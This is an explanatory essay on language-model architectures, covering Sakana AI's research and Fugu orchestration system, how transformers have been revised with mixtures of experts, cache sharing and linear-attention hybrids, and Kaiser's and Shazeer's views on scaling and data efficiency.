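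Until someone runs such a test, the results support only the claim that a recurrent network with private neuron models can learn some step-by-step puzzles better than an LSTM with a similar number of parameters. Whether it could learn language more efficiently than a transformer is unknown.

### Training without backpropagation

Another Sakana project changes how a network learns but not its layout. Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation, in which the network computes an answer and the training program works backward from the error, layer by layer, to find how each parameter contributed to it. Brain cells can't do exactly this, because it requires a precisely timed backward pass through the whole network.

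Predictive coding is an alternative from neuroscience. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network adjusts these activities to reduce the mismatches. Each layer then updates its parameters using only the mismatches next to it. In deep networks, however, the correction spreads slowly from the output and may hardly reach the early layers.

Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, added a running total of the mismatch to each layer:

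λᵢ ← λᵢ + αrᵢ

Here rᵢ is the current mismatch at layer i, α is a step size and λᵢ is the total. A small mismatch that persists builds up into a strong signal, and the correction reaches the early layers sooner. In a network with only linear operations, the totals settle at exactly the values backpropagation would give. For ordinary, nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the method matched backpropagation in networks of up to 128 layers, including deep, narrow ones where standard predictive coding fell behind.

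Sakana AI says the method can train networks of up to 1,000 layers, which is strikingly deep for predictive coding. But the clothes experiment only tests whether the method can match backpropagation on an easy task. It gives no reason to expect that the method will produce better models or need less data.

The benefit might come from different hardware. In the clothes experiment, Seely and Gould's method adjusts all 128 layers of the network in each of 256 rounds per example. Backpropagation also takes 256 stages, 128 forward and 128 back, but it handles only one layer per stage, so their method makes roughly 128 times as many layer updates. If each layer had its own processor, the updates in each round could happen at the same time, and no processor would have to wait for a signal to cross the whole network. Sakana hopes to scale AI across distributed processors this way.

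### Sparse transformers

Sakana's work with Nvidia on sparse networks keeps the transformer but makes it more efficient to run by leaving most of its units idle. Sakana reports gains in speed, memory and energy use for language models with about a billion parameters.

It is the only one of the three research projects that Sakana says works on language models of that size. It addresses Jones's complaint about energy, but it also makes the transformer harder to replace, because any rival must compete with a more efficient version.

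### Fugu

Fugu is a language model that Sakana trained to call other language models. It either answers a user's request alone or divides the work among several models, which may include copies of itself, and combines their results. The user sees only one model. According to Business Standard, Fugu learns which models to involve and how they should communicate, so nobody has to write a fixed procedure for each kind of task. A stronger version, Fugu Ultra, is for long and complicated problems.

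The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) lists Sakana's scores on eleven tests beside those of three models Fugu can call: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This is a selection.

| Test | Fugu | Fugu Ultra | Best of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 |
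| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 92.9 | 93.2 | 88.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| GPQA-D (science questions) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 60.1 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Fugu Ultra beat the best of the three models on seven of the eleven tests, tied on one and did worse on three. A system that only used the best single model for each test could at most have tied, so Fugu Ultra must gain something by choosing different models for different questions or by combining answers. Part of the gain may come from doing more work per question. The Decoder notes that Sakana did not say how much the coordination adds to the cost.

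Sakana also claims that Fugu Ultra is on a par with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, though Fugu Ultra can't call either model. Some users were less impressed. Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher, found it "incredibly slow". His usual programming tests took 30 minutes, and the results were fine but didn't match Fable's. Another user spent five hours' worth of his quota on one request for a game, which needed seven or eight rounds of corrections before it ran. An engineer quoted in Business Standard found that Fugu Ultra came close to another model, GLM 5.2, in one programming test but cost 17 times as much.

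Reports on cost are mixed. Another user had Fugu Ultra and Opus 4.8 build a small game. Fugu Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but he preferred Opus's result. Several developers praised Fugu's code reviews. One of Sakana's early testers said it raised more than twenty issues where other tools raised about three, though some of those issues may not have been real.

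Neither The Decoder nor Business Standard reports what architecture Fugu itself uses. The models it calls are almost certainly transformers, since they belong to the main product lines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fugu would lose much of its ability if those models got worse or became unavailable. It is therefore a new way of using current architectures, and its success would be evidence that adding tools and coordination to them still improves results.

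### Sawara and the distance from research to products

On 26 October 2026, Sakana announced a series of language models, provisionally named Sawara, that it will train from scratch. It plans to release the first, a small model, in spring 2027 if all goes well. David Ha, its chief executive, presented the series as the missing part of a plan for Japan to control its own AI. Sakana already offered Fugu, which coordinates models, and Namazu, which adapts a model to Japanese values through further training.

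Sakana did not name Sawara's architecture in its summary of the announcement. The model could be a transformer, a mixture of attention and recurrence, or something less familiar. A conventional design seems most likely, because Sakana has shown no large language model of any other kind and has given itself only a few months to release this one. A small hint of something less conventional is that in September Sakana appointed Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, as its chief scientific adviser. In his speech at the same event, he described a 1991 design whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, though he was recounting the history of the field, not describing Sawara.

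Like Jones, Ha said that making models larger with ever more data and computation is not the only way forward. He also outlined a plan for Sakana's language models to work alongside world models, with the company's AI Scientist helping to improve both. The plan does not depend on the Continuous Thought Machine.

Sakana's products are therefore very different from its research. This fits Jones's advice, since he asks companies to set aside a little time for exploration, not to stop using what works. Fugu's commercial success or failure is therefore very weak evidence of whether he is right. Sawara could provide better evidence. If Sakana builds it as a standard transformer, the company will have made the safe choice that Jones says everyone makes.

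## How far have current models moved from the 2017 design?

Developers have changed nearly every part of the 2017 transformer, and some now replace three-quarters of its attention layers with a new kind of recurrent layer. A criticism that was fair in 2024 may therefore not apply to a 2026 model, depending on which part of the design it concerns.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their models. Most of what outsiders know comes from organisations that release their models openly, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi).

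### Layout, word order and gates

The 2017 model had one stack of layers to read a sentence and another to write its translation. Today's language models keep only a version of the second stack, and they treat the question and the answer as one continuous text. Shazeer and Kaiser were among the Google researchers who tried this "decoder-only" design in early 2018 to write Wikipedia-style articles. OpenAI's GPT series then made it standard.

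To mark word order, most later models have replaced the original pattern of sines and cosines with a rotation. They turn each query and key through an angle that grows with the token's position. At 10 degrees per position, a query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40, a difference of 30. At positions 107 and 104 the difference is also 30, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they sit in the text. (Real models use many different angles at once.)

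Developers disagree about whether models still need the rotation. Alibaba's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that removing it made little difference at first, but the finished model was much more likely to go on writing without end. The Korean company Upstage left it out, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), and relies on recurrent layers to track order.

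The small network that processes each token after attention has also changed. In 2017 it multiplied the token's vector x by a matrix, set any negative numbers to zero and multiplied by a second matrix. In 2020 Shazeer tested versions with a gate, in which two copies of the signal multiply each other. The most popular is SwiGLU:

- 2017: W₂ max(0, W₁x)
- SwiGLU: W₂ (swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x)

Here swish(z) is z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Shazeer had no explanation for why gates helped and credited "divine benevolence". DeepSeek's latest models use SwiGLU. Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest model, uses a variant, and *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives its formula. The two produce nearly the same output for ordinary inputs. For example, inputs of 1 and 2 give 1.46 with SwiGLU and 1.43 with K3's gate. For extreme inputs of 20 and 100, SwiGLU gives 2,000 while K3's gate gives about 100. The smaller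 output probably helps keep training stable.

### Mixture of experts

Shazeer's most important contribution since 2017 is probably the mixture of experts. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small learned router scores every expert (sub-network) for each token. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Shazeer led the work that made this practical in January 2017, five months before the transformer appeared, and used it with recurrent networks. He later helped bring it to transformers in GShard, a model with over 600 billion parameters that ran two experts per token, according to the Chinese-language survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

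Developers have since taken the idea much further. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a successor that has 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion. In each layer, the successor sends each token to 16 of 896 experts, plus two more that process every token.

K3 does about 208 billion operations per token, by the usual rule of two operations for each parameter used. A dense model of the same size would do 5.6 trillion. K3 does only about one and a half times as much work per token as a dense model with 70 billion parameters, though it has 40 times as many parameters. This saves computation but not storage, because any expert might be needed for the next token. At 16 bits each, K3's parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill 70 chips with 80 GB of memory each.

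### What a long text costs in memory

To generate a new token, a transformer needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The model keeps them in a cache to avoid recomputing them every time.

A model might have 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel) of width 128. For each token, it stores one key and one value per head in each layer, which makes 80 × 64 × 128 × 2, or about 1.3 million numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, that is 2.6 MB per token. A text of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, needs 344 GB for a single user. That is more than four 80 GB chips can hold, even before counting the model's parameters.

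In 2019, Shazeer proposed multi-query attention as a remedy. Each head keeps its own queries, but all heads share one set of keys and values. Other Google researchers later found a compromise in which each small group of heads shares one set, and this became common. The table applies these methods to the example.

| Design | Per token | 131,072 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head has its own keys and values | 2.6 MB | 344 GB | 2,749 GB |
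| Groups of eight heads share | 0.33 MB | 43 GB | 344 GB |
| Groups share, and recurrent layers replace three in four attention layers | 0.08 MB | 11 GB | 86 GB |
| All 64 heads share, attention in every layer | 0.04 MB | 5.4 GB | 43 GB |

The third design also needs a fixed amount of memory for its recurrent layers, however long the text is. If each of a layer's 64 heads stores a 128-by-128 matrix at 16 bits, all 60 layers take about 0.13 GB.

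Sharing the same keys and values across all heads, as in the last row, gives the smallest cache but can reduce quality because the heads have less to work with. Cache size also affects speed, because the chip must read the stored keys and values again for every token it writes. This affects a reasoning model that writes 50,000 tokens before answering more than it affected translation models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the computing resources that attention needs on long texts a basic constraint on further gains from longer reasoning.

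Their solution keeps attention in every layer but reduces the number of entries it reads. The model blends the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the layout of the smaller version, V4-Flash. In 21 layers, a low-compute scoring step picks 512 entries for each query. Another 20 layers read a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens, or 8,192 entries for a text of a million tokens. The layers also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek says that for a million tokens, the resulting cache is about 2 per cent of the size a common group-sharing design would need. In our example, that would reduce 344 GB to about 7 GB.

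### How a linear-attention layer remembers

The other approach is to stop storing every token. In ordinary attention, the weight of an earlier token depends on e raised to the power of q·k, where q is the new query and k the old key. Nobody can split this expression exactly into one part for the query and another for the key, at least not with a small, fixed set of numbers, so the model has to keep every key until the query arrives. Linear attention replaces it with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some simpler function applied to each vector separately. The sum over earlier tokens can then be rearranged:

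Σ (φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = (Σ vⱼφ(kⱼ)ᵀ) φ(q)

The bracketed part on the right does not involve the query. It is a fixed-size matrix to which the layer adds each new token. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that such a layer is a recurrent network whose hidden state has d² + d numbers per head, where d is the head's width. A width of 128 gives 16,512 numbers per head.

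Simple addition has an obvious flaw. If a program sets a variable to 2 and later to 5, the memory will hold 7. Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Qwen uses, first looks up what it already has under the new key and then writes only the correction:

e = v − αSk

S ← αS + βekᵀ

S is the memory, k and v are the new key and value, and e is the error in what the memory currently returns. The layer computes new values of α and β for each token. A smaller α makes old information fade faster, and a larger β makes the correction stronger. State-space layers such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size memory that fades and takes in new information, but they lack this correction step.

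In the following example, α and β are both 1, each key has two entries, and each value is a single number, so the memory has two entries.

| Step | Key | New value | Memory afterwards | Value now stored under (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 5 | (4, 5) | 4 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | (6.16, 7.88) | 6.16 |

The third step correctly replaces 2 with 5. At the fourth, the new key overlaps with both old ones. The memory returned 6.4 for the new key instead of 10, so the layer adds a correction of 3.6 along that key. The memory will now return 10 for it, but the first value has drifted from 4 to 6.16. A memory with two entries can hold two perpendicular keys exactly, but adding a third has to change what it returns for them. A head of width 128 has room for 128 perpendicular keys, while a text of 131,072 tokens has 1,024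 times that many. Training can teach the layer which tokens to ignore, but the layer can't keep everything.

These layers avoid the step-by-step computation that made older recurrent networks slow to train. Each update only multiplies the memory and adds to it, so a chip can combine many updates before the memory they apply to has been computed. A traditional recurrent network can't do this because it passes its state through a nonlinear function at every step.

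Allowing β to go as high as 2 lets the layer track certain changes of state. Suppose the memory holds 1 and the layer writes the value 0 under the same key. With β at 1, the memory becomes 0, but with β at 2, the correction overshoots and the memory becomes −1. Repeating the write brings the memory back to 1, so the layer can switch between two states. Solar Open 2 and *Olmo Hybrid* use this version, while Qwen keeps β below 1.

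### Why hybrids keep some attention

A hybrid model does most of its processing in recurrent layers and uses a few attention layers to look things up exactly. It usually has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. *CRANE* (2026) counts 36 linear-attention layers and 12 full-attention layers in Qwen3-Next, and Solar Open 2 has the same number of each. K3 also uses the three-to-one ratio, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the model's technical report.

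In "Olmo Hybrid", researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used small models trained on short pieces of code to show that transformers and recurrent models are good at different tasks. In a recall test, a program sets a long list of bits and then asks for one of them. With 128 bits, a purely recurrent model was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The transformer was nearly perfect and the hybrid perfect. When the task was to follow a variable through many updates, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed close to perfect.

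A third test combined the two. The model had to track a pointer as a program moved it around, then report the bit it pointed to. The transformer and the recurrent model got worse as the task grew, while the hybrid stayed essentially perfect. Without the larger β, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57 per cent after 128 updates. The researchers also proved that hybrids can solve problems of this kind that neither transformers nor recurrent models can solve alone, though *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that part of the proof relies on an unproven conjecture. It gives a separate proof for hybrids that needs no such assumption and still applies when the models may write out a small amount of working.

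Not everyone has adopted hybrids. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large Korean model that uses latent attention, which stores a compressed vector instead of full keys and values. The table compares five open models from 2026.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | One layer in four, the rest recurrent |
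| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | Compressed |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion (4.8%) | Latent |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion (6.0%) | One layer in four, the rest recurrent |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 6 billion (4.8%) | One layer in four, the rest recurrent |

The Qwen model also has 51 billion parameters in lookup tables outside the main network.

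### Do hybrids win at equal computation?

Finished models are poor evidence about architecture because developers change many things at once. Moonshot claims K3 uses computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but credits new data and training methods as well as the new layers. In a fair comparison, two models are trained the same way and differ only in design. Moonshot's earlier report *Kimi Linear* claimed to be the first to show a linear-attention hybrid beating full attention in such a comparison.

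"Olmo Hybrid" describes the largest comparison of this kind that anyone outside a company has published in detail. The Allen Institute trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on 5.5 trillion tokens to match its existing transformer, Olmo 3, which was trained on 5.9 trillion. The hybrid needed 35 per cent fewer tokens to reach the transformer's prediction error on web text, and 49 per cent fewer to reach its score on the academic test MMLU. Each token took about the same amount of computation to process in both models, so the savings in computation were similar.

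| Test | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, after initial training | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Programming, after initial training | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Programming, after a second stage | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions), after a second stage | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Finding details in 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Finding details in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The last two rows use the same method to prepare both models for long texts. When the researchers instead removed the hybrid's rotary positions, its score at 64,000 tokens rose to 85.0. The weaker result on short texts illustrates that recurrent layers still lose some precision. The comparison was less even in the second stage than in the first, because the hybrid was trained on a newer selection of data.

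Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to the last few thousand tokens. The hybrid replaced those layers, so the comparison did not include a model with full attention throughout. Alibaba ran that comparison with models of 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, each trained on 480 billion tokens. Averaged over nine tests, full attention scored 49.9 and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid 53.8. A third model, with sliding windows of only 128 tokens in three layers out of four, scored 51.2. Shortening the range of attention in most layers, without any recurrence, therefore produced about a third of the hybrid's advantage over full attention. Vaswani and colleagues suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens in 2017 to save computation, and it seems that this can also improve quality.

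The apparent size of the advantage also depends on how it is measured. Upstage found that linear attention without rotary positions reached a given prediction error with 17 per cent fewer tokens than its previous design. But when it compared the complete new design with the old one, in models of 10 billion parameters, the new one reached 55 per cent on MMLU with 210 billion tokens, while the old one needed 671 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the new design needed 210 billion tokens and the old one 377 billion. Prediction error is a steadier measure than the MMLU score, which showed the largest gap.

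The Allen Institute also fitted a scaling law to each design, using models of up to a billion parameters. It is the formula for looped transformers without the repeats, so N counts all the parameters:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

With both exponents set at 0.22 for every design, B, the constant for training data, was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, a statistically significant difference. Because the exponent is so small, when B is 12 per cent lower, the last term reaches the same value with over 40 per cent fewer tokens. The researchers project that hybrids need 1.3 times fewer tokens than transformers at a billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. A purely recurrent model did worse than the transformer at the smaller size but should need 1.7 times fewer tokens at the larger.

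Projecting from one billion parameters to 70 billion is risky, even though the formulas predicted the error of the finished 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3 per cent. For a training budget of 10²² operations, the projected hybrid lead over the transformer is 0.042, with a margin of error that runs from a hybrid lead of 0.14 to a transformer lead of 0.06. Hybrids are probably more efficient at the sizes people have tested, and could plausibly remain so at the frontier, but nobody has published a like-for-like comparison at that scale.

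### Replacement or revision?

Gates, experts, shared keys and compressed attention are clearly revisions of the 2017 design. Hybrids are also better described as revisions, though they are a harder case because they bring back recurrence in most layers, and the defining decision of 2017 was to do without it. They keep the stack of layers, the separate network for each token and the parallel training, and they still rely on attention for exact recall. The Allen Institute could swap the new layers into Olmo 3 with only small adjustments to their size. Upstage started Solar Open 2 with 5.7 billion parameters copied from its all-attention predecessor, including some used in the new recurrent layers. In a test on a slightly smaller version, copying parameters cut the tokens needed to reach a given error from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion. Upstage still calls Solar Open 2 a transformer. A purely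 recurrent model that could match these would be a replacement, but none of the five in the table is such a model.

If hybrids count as revisions of the 2017 design, some of the authors' complaints from 2024 are out of date. Gomez objected that transformers used memory inefficiently and had hardly changed in years. In the worked example, sharing keys and adding recurrent layers together cut the cache for a long text by a factor of 32. Someone on stage with him expected the field to end up with a hybrid, and much of it has. But Gomez also hoped that models would reuse their parameters and become ten times smaller, and mixtures of experts have taken the field in the opposite direction.

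Polosukhin's complaint about "2+2" still applies, since neither mixture-of-experts layers nor recurrent layers adjust the amount of computation to the difficulty of the question. Other critics raise problems that a smaller cache cannot solve. Zuzanna Stamirowska, the chief executive of Pathway, told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, that transformers are poorly suited to dealing with time and learning from experience. A recurrent layer gives a model a running state, but it does not enable the model to learn anything lasting from experience.

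Hybrids have spread without the overwhelming advantage that Jones thought a successor would need, because a company can adopt them one layer at a time and keep most of its software. Making them run fast on the hardware still took some work, and Alibaba wrote special software that runs the new layers two to three times as fast. Jones could fairly call these changes more tinkering with the same design. But if his opponents count every successful variant as a transformer, they can't also cite the transformer's survival as evidence that he is wrong.

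The comparisons are good evidence that the 2017 design was not the most efficient one available. They are much weaker evidence about AGI. The fitted laws show no reliable difference in the exponents or in E, the error that remains however large the model gets. On this evidence, a hybrid's error falls along much the same curve as a transformer's, but the hybrid needs less data to reach the same error.

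## What do the other seven authors say about scaling and new architectures?

Kaiser and Shazeer both expect today's models to keep improving, but think they need far too much data to learn. Kaiser looks mainly to training for a solution. Shazeer has talked more about extra computation and automated research, although he now leads architecture research at OpenAI. Vaswani's team has studied how much a model learns before reinforcement learning begins. The views below from Gomez, Uszkoreit and Polosukhin date from the March 2024 panel, before the first reasoning models, and may be out of date.

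### Kaiser's test: learning from less data

Kaiser (2025), in *Learning Powerful Models*, a talk for OpenAI's online community, judged progress in AI by whether machines can learn from less data. He had taken a self-driving car in San Francisco that couldn't have driven him over the bridge to Berkeley, though a person with as much practice in the city could drive anywhere in California. He thinks this need for data also holds AI back in science, where a mathematician may have only three or four papers on the object she is studying.

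He says a model learns from less data if it can do more computation. He compares three kinds of model by the memory and computation each can use.

| Model | Working memory | Computation | Parallel? | What it can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Fixed | Grows with the length of the text | Hardly | Any text |
| Transformer | Grows with the length of the text | Grows with the square of the length | Yes, in training | Any text |
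| Reasoning model | Grows with its chain of thought | Grows with the square of the chain's length | No, it writes one token at a time | Problems with checkable answers, after training on general text |

A reasoning model is usually still a transformer. It is more powerful because it sets the length of its own chain of thought. By Kaiser's rule, a 100-token question requires about 100², or 10,000, comparisons between tokens. If the model then writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the number of comparisons rises to about 2.5 billion.

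Kaiser doubts that making models bigger would achieve the same thing. The first work on scaling laws suggested that larger models might need less training data, but later corrections showed that the amount of text needed grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Around the time of GPT-3.5, he and his colleagues tested models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the models solved about 35 per cent. On that trend, reaching 60 per cent would take hundreds of trillions of parameters (100 trillion is about 36 times as many as Kimi K3 has) and more text than the internet holds.

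Reasoning models improved much faster than that. On AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, GPT-4 solved about 13 per cent of the problems. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 56 per cent and o1 solved 83 per cent. By October 2025, the best models solved more than 90 per cent. Kaiser sees this as proof that reasoning models learn from less data, since OpenAI trained them on a set of mathematics and programming problems that is far smaller than the internet.

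His figures are good evidence that a new training method can achieve what scaling alone would have achieved only at enormous cost. They are weaker evidence about how much data the method needs. The reasoning models started from a model already trained on most of the internet, and part of the improvement comes from using more computation on each question. In reinforcement learning, the model also attempts each problem many times, so it can need few problems but a great deal of computation. As a hypothetical example, a model that made 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, writing 5,000 tokens per attempt, would generate 32 billion tokens in training.

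Tools reduce the need for training data in a more obvious way. Kaiser gives the example of asking when the San Francisco zoo opens. An older model had to memorise every zoo's opening hours, which might have changed since its training. A reasoning model can learn from a few examples to search the web and read the answer, and then do the same for any zoo.

### What Kaiser thinks is missing

Kaiser says the main obstacle is that reasoning models can learn only from problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning depends on a signal of whether each attempt succeeded. A program can easily check whether an answer is 15, but it can't reliably tell whether a joke was funny. He imagines ChatGPT going to a bar, where it would have to remember what an old friend likes, work out what a new acquaintance might enjoy, and say something that suits them both. He thinks science needs the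 same skills, because scientists rely on intuition and metaphor as well as proofs.

He named two smaller obstacles. One is the lack of parallelism. A model spent 23 minutes on one International Mathematical Olympiad problem, and a developer can't simply divide its chain of reasoning among more chips, because each token depends on the ones before it. Kaiser wants models to learn in training how to split up their reasoning, but he said nobody yet knew the best way to do it.

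The other is memory, because every token of reasoning stays in the model's context, the text it can look back at. In the earlier example of a model with 80 layers, 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take up 131 GB if every attention head kept its own keys and values, and 16 GB if groups of eight heads shared them.

When asked about architectural and algorithmic bottlenecks, Kaiser said he wasn't sure the solution lay in the design of the network, although at least the last of these sounds like a problem with the architecture. He thought it mattered more how the whole system learns its chains of reasoning. If a model writes 200 steps and gets the right answer, but 60 of the steps were a useless detour, a simple reward strengthens all 200. Finding out which steps helped is a training problem, and it would remain even if a recurrent network had written them.

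Earlier in the session, a student asked whether the current recipe, a transformer trained on a lot of text and then improved with reinforcement learning, could lead "to where we want". Kaiser answered "maybe yes", if one defines the recipe broadly. His answer is close to the claim that current architectures are enough for AGI with new training methods and tools, although neither he nor the student mentioned AGI. He had reason to be careful, because he remembered that in 2014 some researchers thought the recurrent network might be the last model anyone would need.

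He returned to the subject in a June 2026 interview on Unsupervised Learning. The programme's notes, which are not his own words, describe him as a strong believer in what current methods have achieved but unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do. The chapter list includes what comes after transformers, generalisation in the physical world, and reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers. Eight months earlier he had seen the last of these as the main obstacle, so he apparently didn't consider it solved. The notes don't establish whether he now thinks the architecture is more of the problem.

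### Shazeer on spending more per answer

Shazeer gave his fullest account while he was still at Google, in a joint interview with Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. Metacast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* (2025) dates the episode to 12 February 2025, but Dean mentioned that the NeurIPS conference was the week before. They therefore probably recorded it in December 2024, about three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

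In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Patel asked whether AI's capabilities might grow at an ever faster rate. Shazeer thought it quite possible and named test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers, as one of the big areas of improvement in the near future. He also extended his paperback price comparison from the March 2024 panel, saying that a model was 10,000 times cheaper than a customer-support agent and at least a million times cheaper than a software engineer, doctor or lawyer. A company could therefore use a thousand times as much computation on an engineering question and still pay a thousandth of what an engineer would cost.

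He expected "an explosion" from making models think harder, on top of continued gains from ordinary training, so he clearly thought current architectures were enough for further gains. His argument depends on extra computation producing better answers. Dean said that using ten times as much computation did help, but less than he wanted.

As an example of how far there was to go, Dean said that models could break a problem into perhaps ten steps and solve it 80 per cent of the time. He wanted them to handle 100 to 1,000 steps and succeed 90 per cent of the time. Shazeer replied that this didn't require new hardware, "but we'll take it". If every step is equally likely to go wrong, and one mistake ruins the answer, then a model that solves ten-step problems 80 per cent of the time gets each step right 97.8 per cent of the time. At that rate it would solve a 100-step problem only 11 per cent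 of the time. To succeed 90 per cent of the time over 1,000 steps, it would have to get each step right 99.99 per cent of the time, which means about 200 times fewer errors. A model that notices its own mistakes could reach the same target with less accurate steps.

Shazeer has also described predicting the next word as "AI complete", meaning that a system that did it well enough could do almost anything. This is a claim about the task and leaves open which architecture is needed, so it doesn't amount to support for scaling alone. In the early 2000s he worked on language models at Google that counted how often sequences of words occurred, and he never thought those would become artificial intelligence. Progress on the same task required a better design.

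### Shazeer on where new designs come from

In the interview with Patel, Shazeer said that algorithms have followed hardware. On modern chips, moving data takes far more resources than arithmetic. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes N³ multiplications but involves only about 3N² numbers, including the result. The chip does about 33 multiplications for every number it moves when N is 100, and about 333 when N is 1,000. Shazeer said deep learning took off roughly because people could build it out of operations like this.

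Dean thought that if memory had become cheap instead of arithmetic, AI would rely much more on looking things up in very large memories. Shazeer wasn't sure what AI would look like in that case. Both answers fit Hooker's account of the hardware lottery. They suggest that Shazeer sees the transformer as a good match for current chips, without claiming it would be best on others.

The two men also discussed how attention's computation grows with the square of the input's length. Dean wanted models that could attend to trillions of tokens, such as the whole internet or all of someone's emails and photos, but going from a million tokens to a trillion would take a trillion times as many comparisons. He said this would need new approximations to attention. Shazeer said a model can store perhaps one fact per parameter, whereas each token in its context might take up between a kilobyte and a megabyte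 of memory. He thought there might be better ways of reaching that information, and said people were working on them.

Researchers could look for a better design by testing many ideas. Shazeer estimated that an idea a brilliant researcher feels certain about has a 2 per cent chance of working. If the chances were independent, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one of 100 such ideas would work. Leading laboratories had perhaps a million times as much computing power as it took to train the first transformer, so they could test ideas in small experiments, and AI systems might soon run those experiments.

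Two things would slow this down. Shazeer estimates that improvements that work separately fail to work together about half the time, and the largest training runs are still single experiments, which more ideas can't speed up. Researchers also tend to have similar ideas, so the true chance of success would be lower than 87 per cent.

Jones and Shazeer agree that AI needs more exploration. Jones wants companies to give people time for strange ideas, while Shazeer expects automated researchers to make exploration easier. If Shazeer is right, a company wouldn't have to choose between improving the transformer and replacing it, because better transformers would do much of the search for a replacement.

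Shazeer was very optimistic about where this leads. Patel later asked whether progress would be gradual or feed on itself, with each generation of AI helping to build the next. Shazeer expected "a lot of acceleration" and joked that he had stopped cleaning his garage because he was waiting for the robots. When Patel asked about demand for computing in 2030, Shazeer predicted that the world economy would grow a hundredfold. To do that by 2030, it would have to grow about 150 per cent a year, compared with the usual rate of around 3. Dean said he wasn't sure he agreed completely. Shazeer was speaking loosely, but the remark suggests he doesn't think current methods are nearly exhausted.

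### A thousandfold gap

Shazeer was more critical in May 2026, about a month before he left for OpenAI. He appeared with Dean, Vinyals and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind during Google's annual developer conference. He said that people learn about a thousand times more efficiently than language models, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. A person might hear a billion words in a lifetime, while a model trains on trillions.

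A billion words over 80 years is about 34,000 a day, which is high but plausible for someone who reads and talks a lot. Olmo 3, the transformer in the Allen Institute's comparison, trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, nearly 6,000 times the person's billion words.

Kavukcuoglu objected that evolution had already trained people before birth. Shazeer answered that "the source code is actually quite small". The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which amount to about 750 megabytes. Kimi K3's parameters take up 5.6 terabytes, over 7,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to contain much of what a language model learns from text, but it could easily contain a good layout for a brain and good rules for learning. If that is what evolution supplied, both men are right, and the gap between people and models is a reason to look for better architectures and training methods.

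Comparisons between architectures suggest how hard this thousandfold gap would be to close. The Allen Institute's hybrid needed 35 per cent fewer tokens than a transformer, making it about 1.5 times as efficient. Reaching a factor of a thousand would take 16 successive improvements of that size, even if they all worked together, and Shazeer estimated that they often wouldn't. A single larger discovery might be more realistic than 16 small ones, but he didn't say what it might be.

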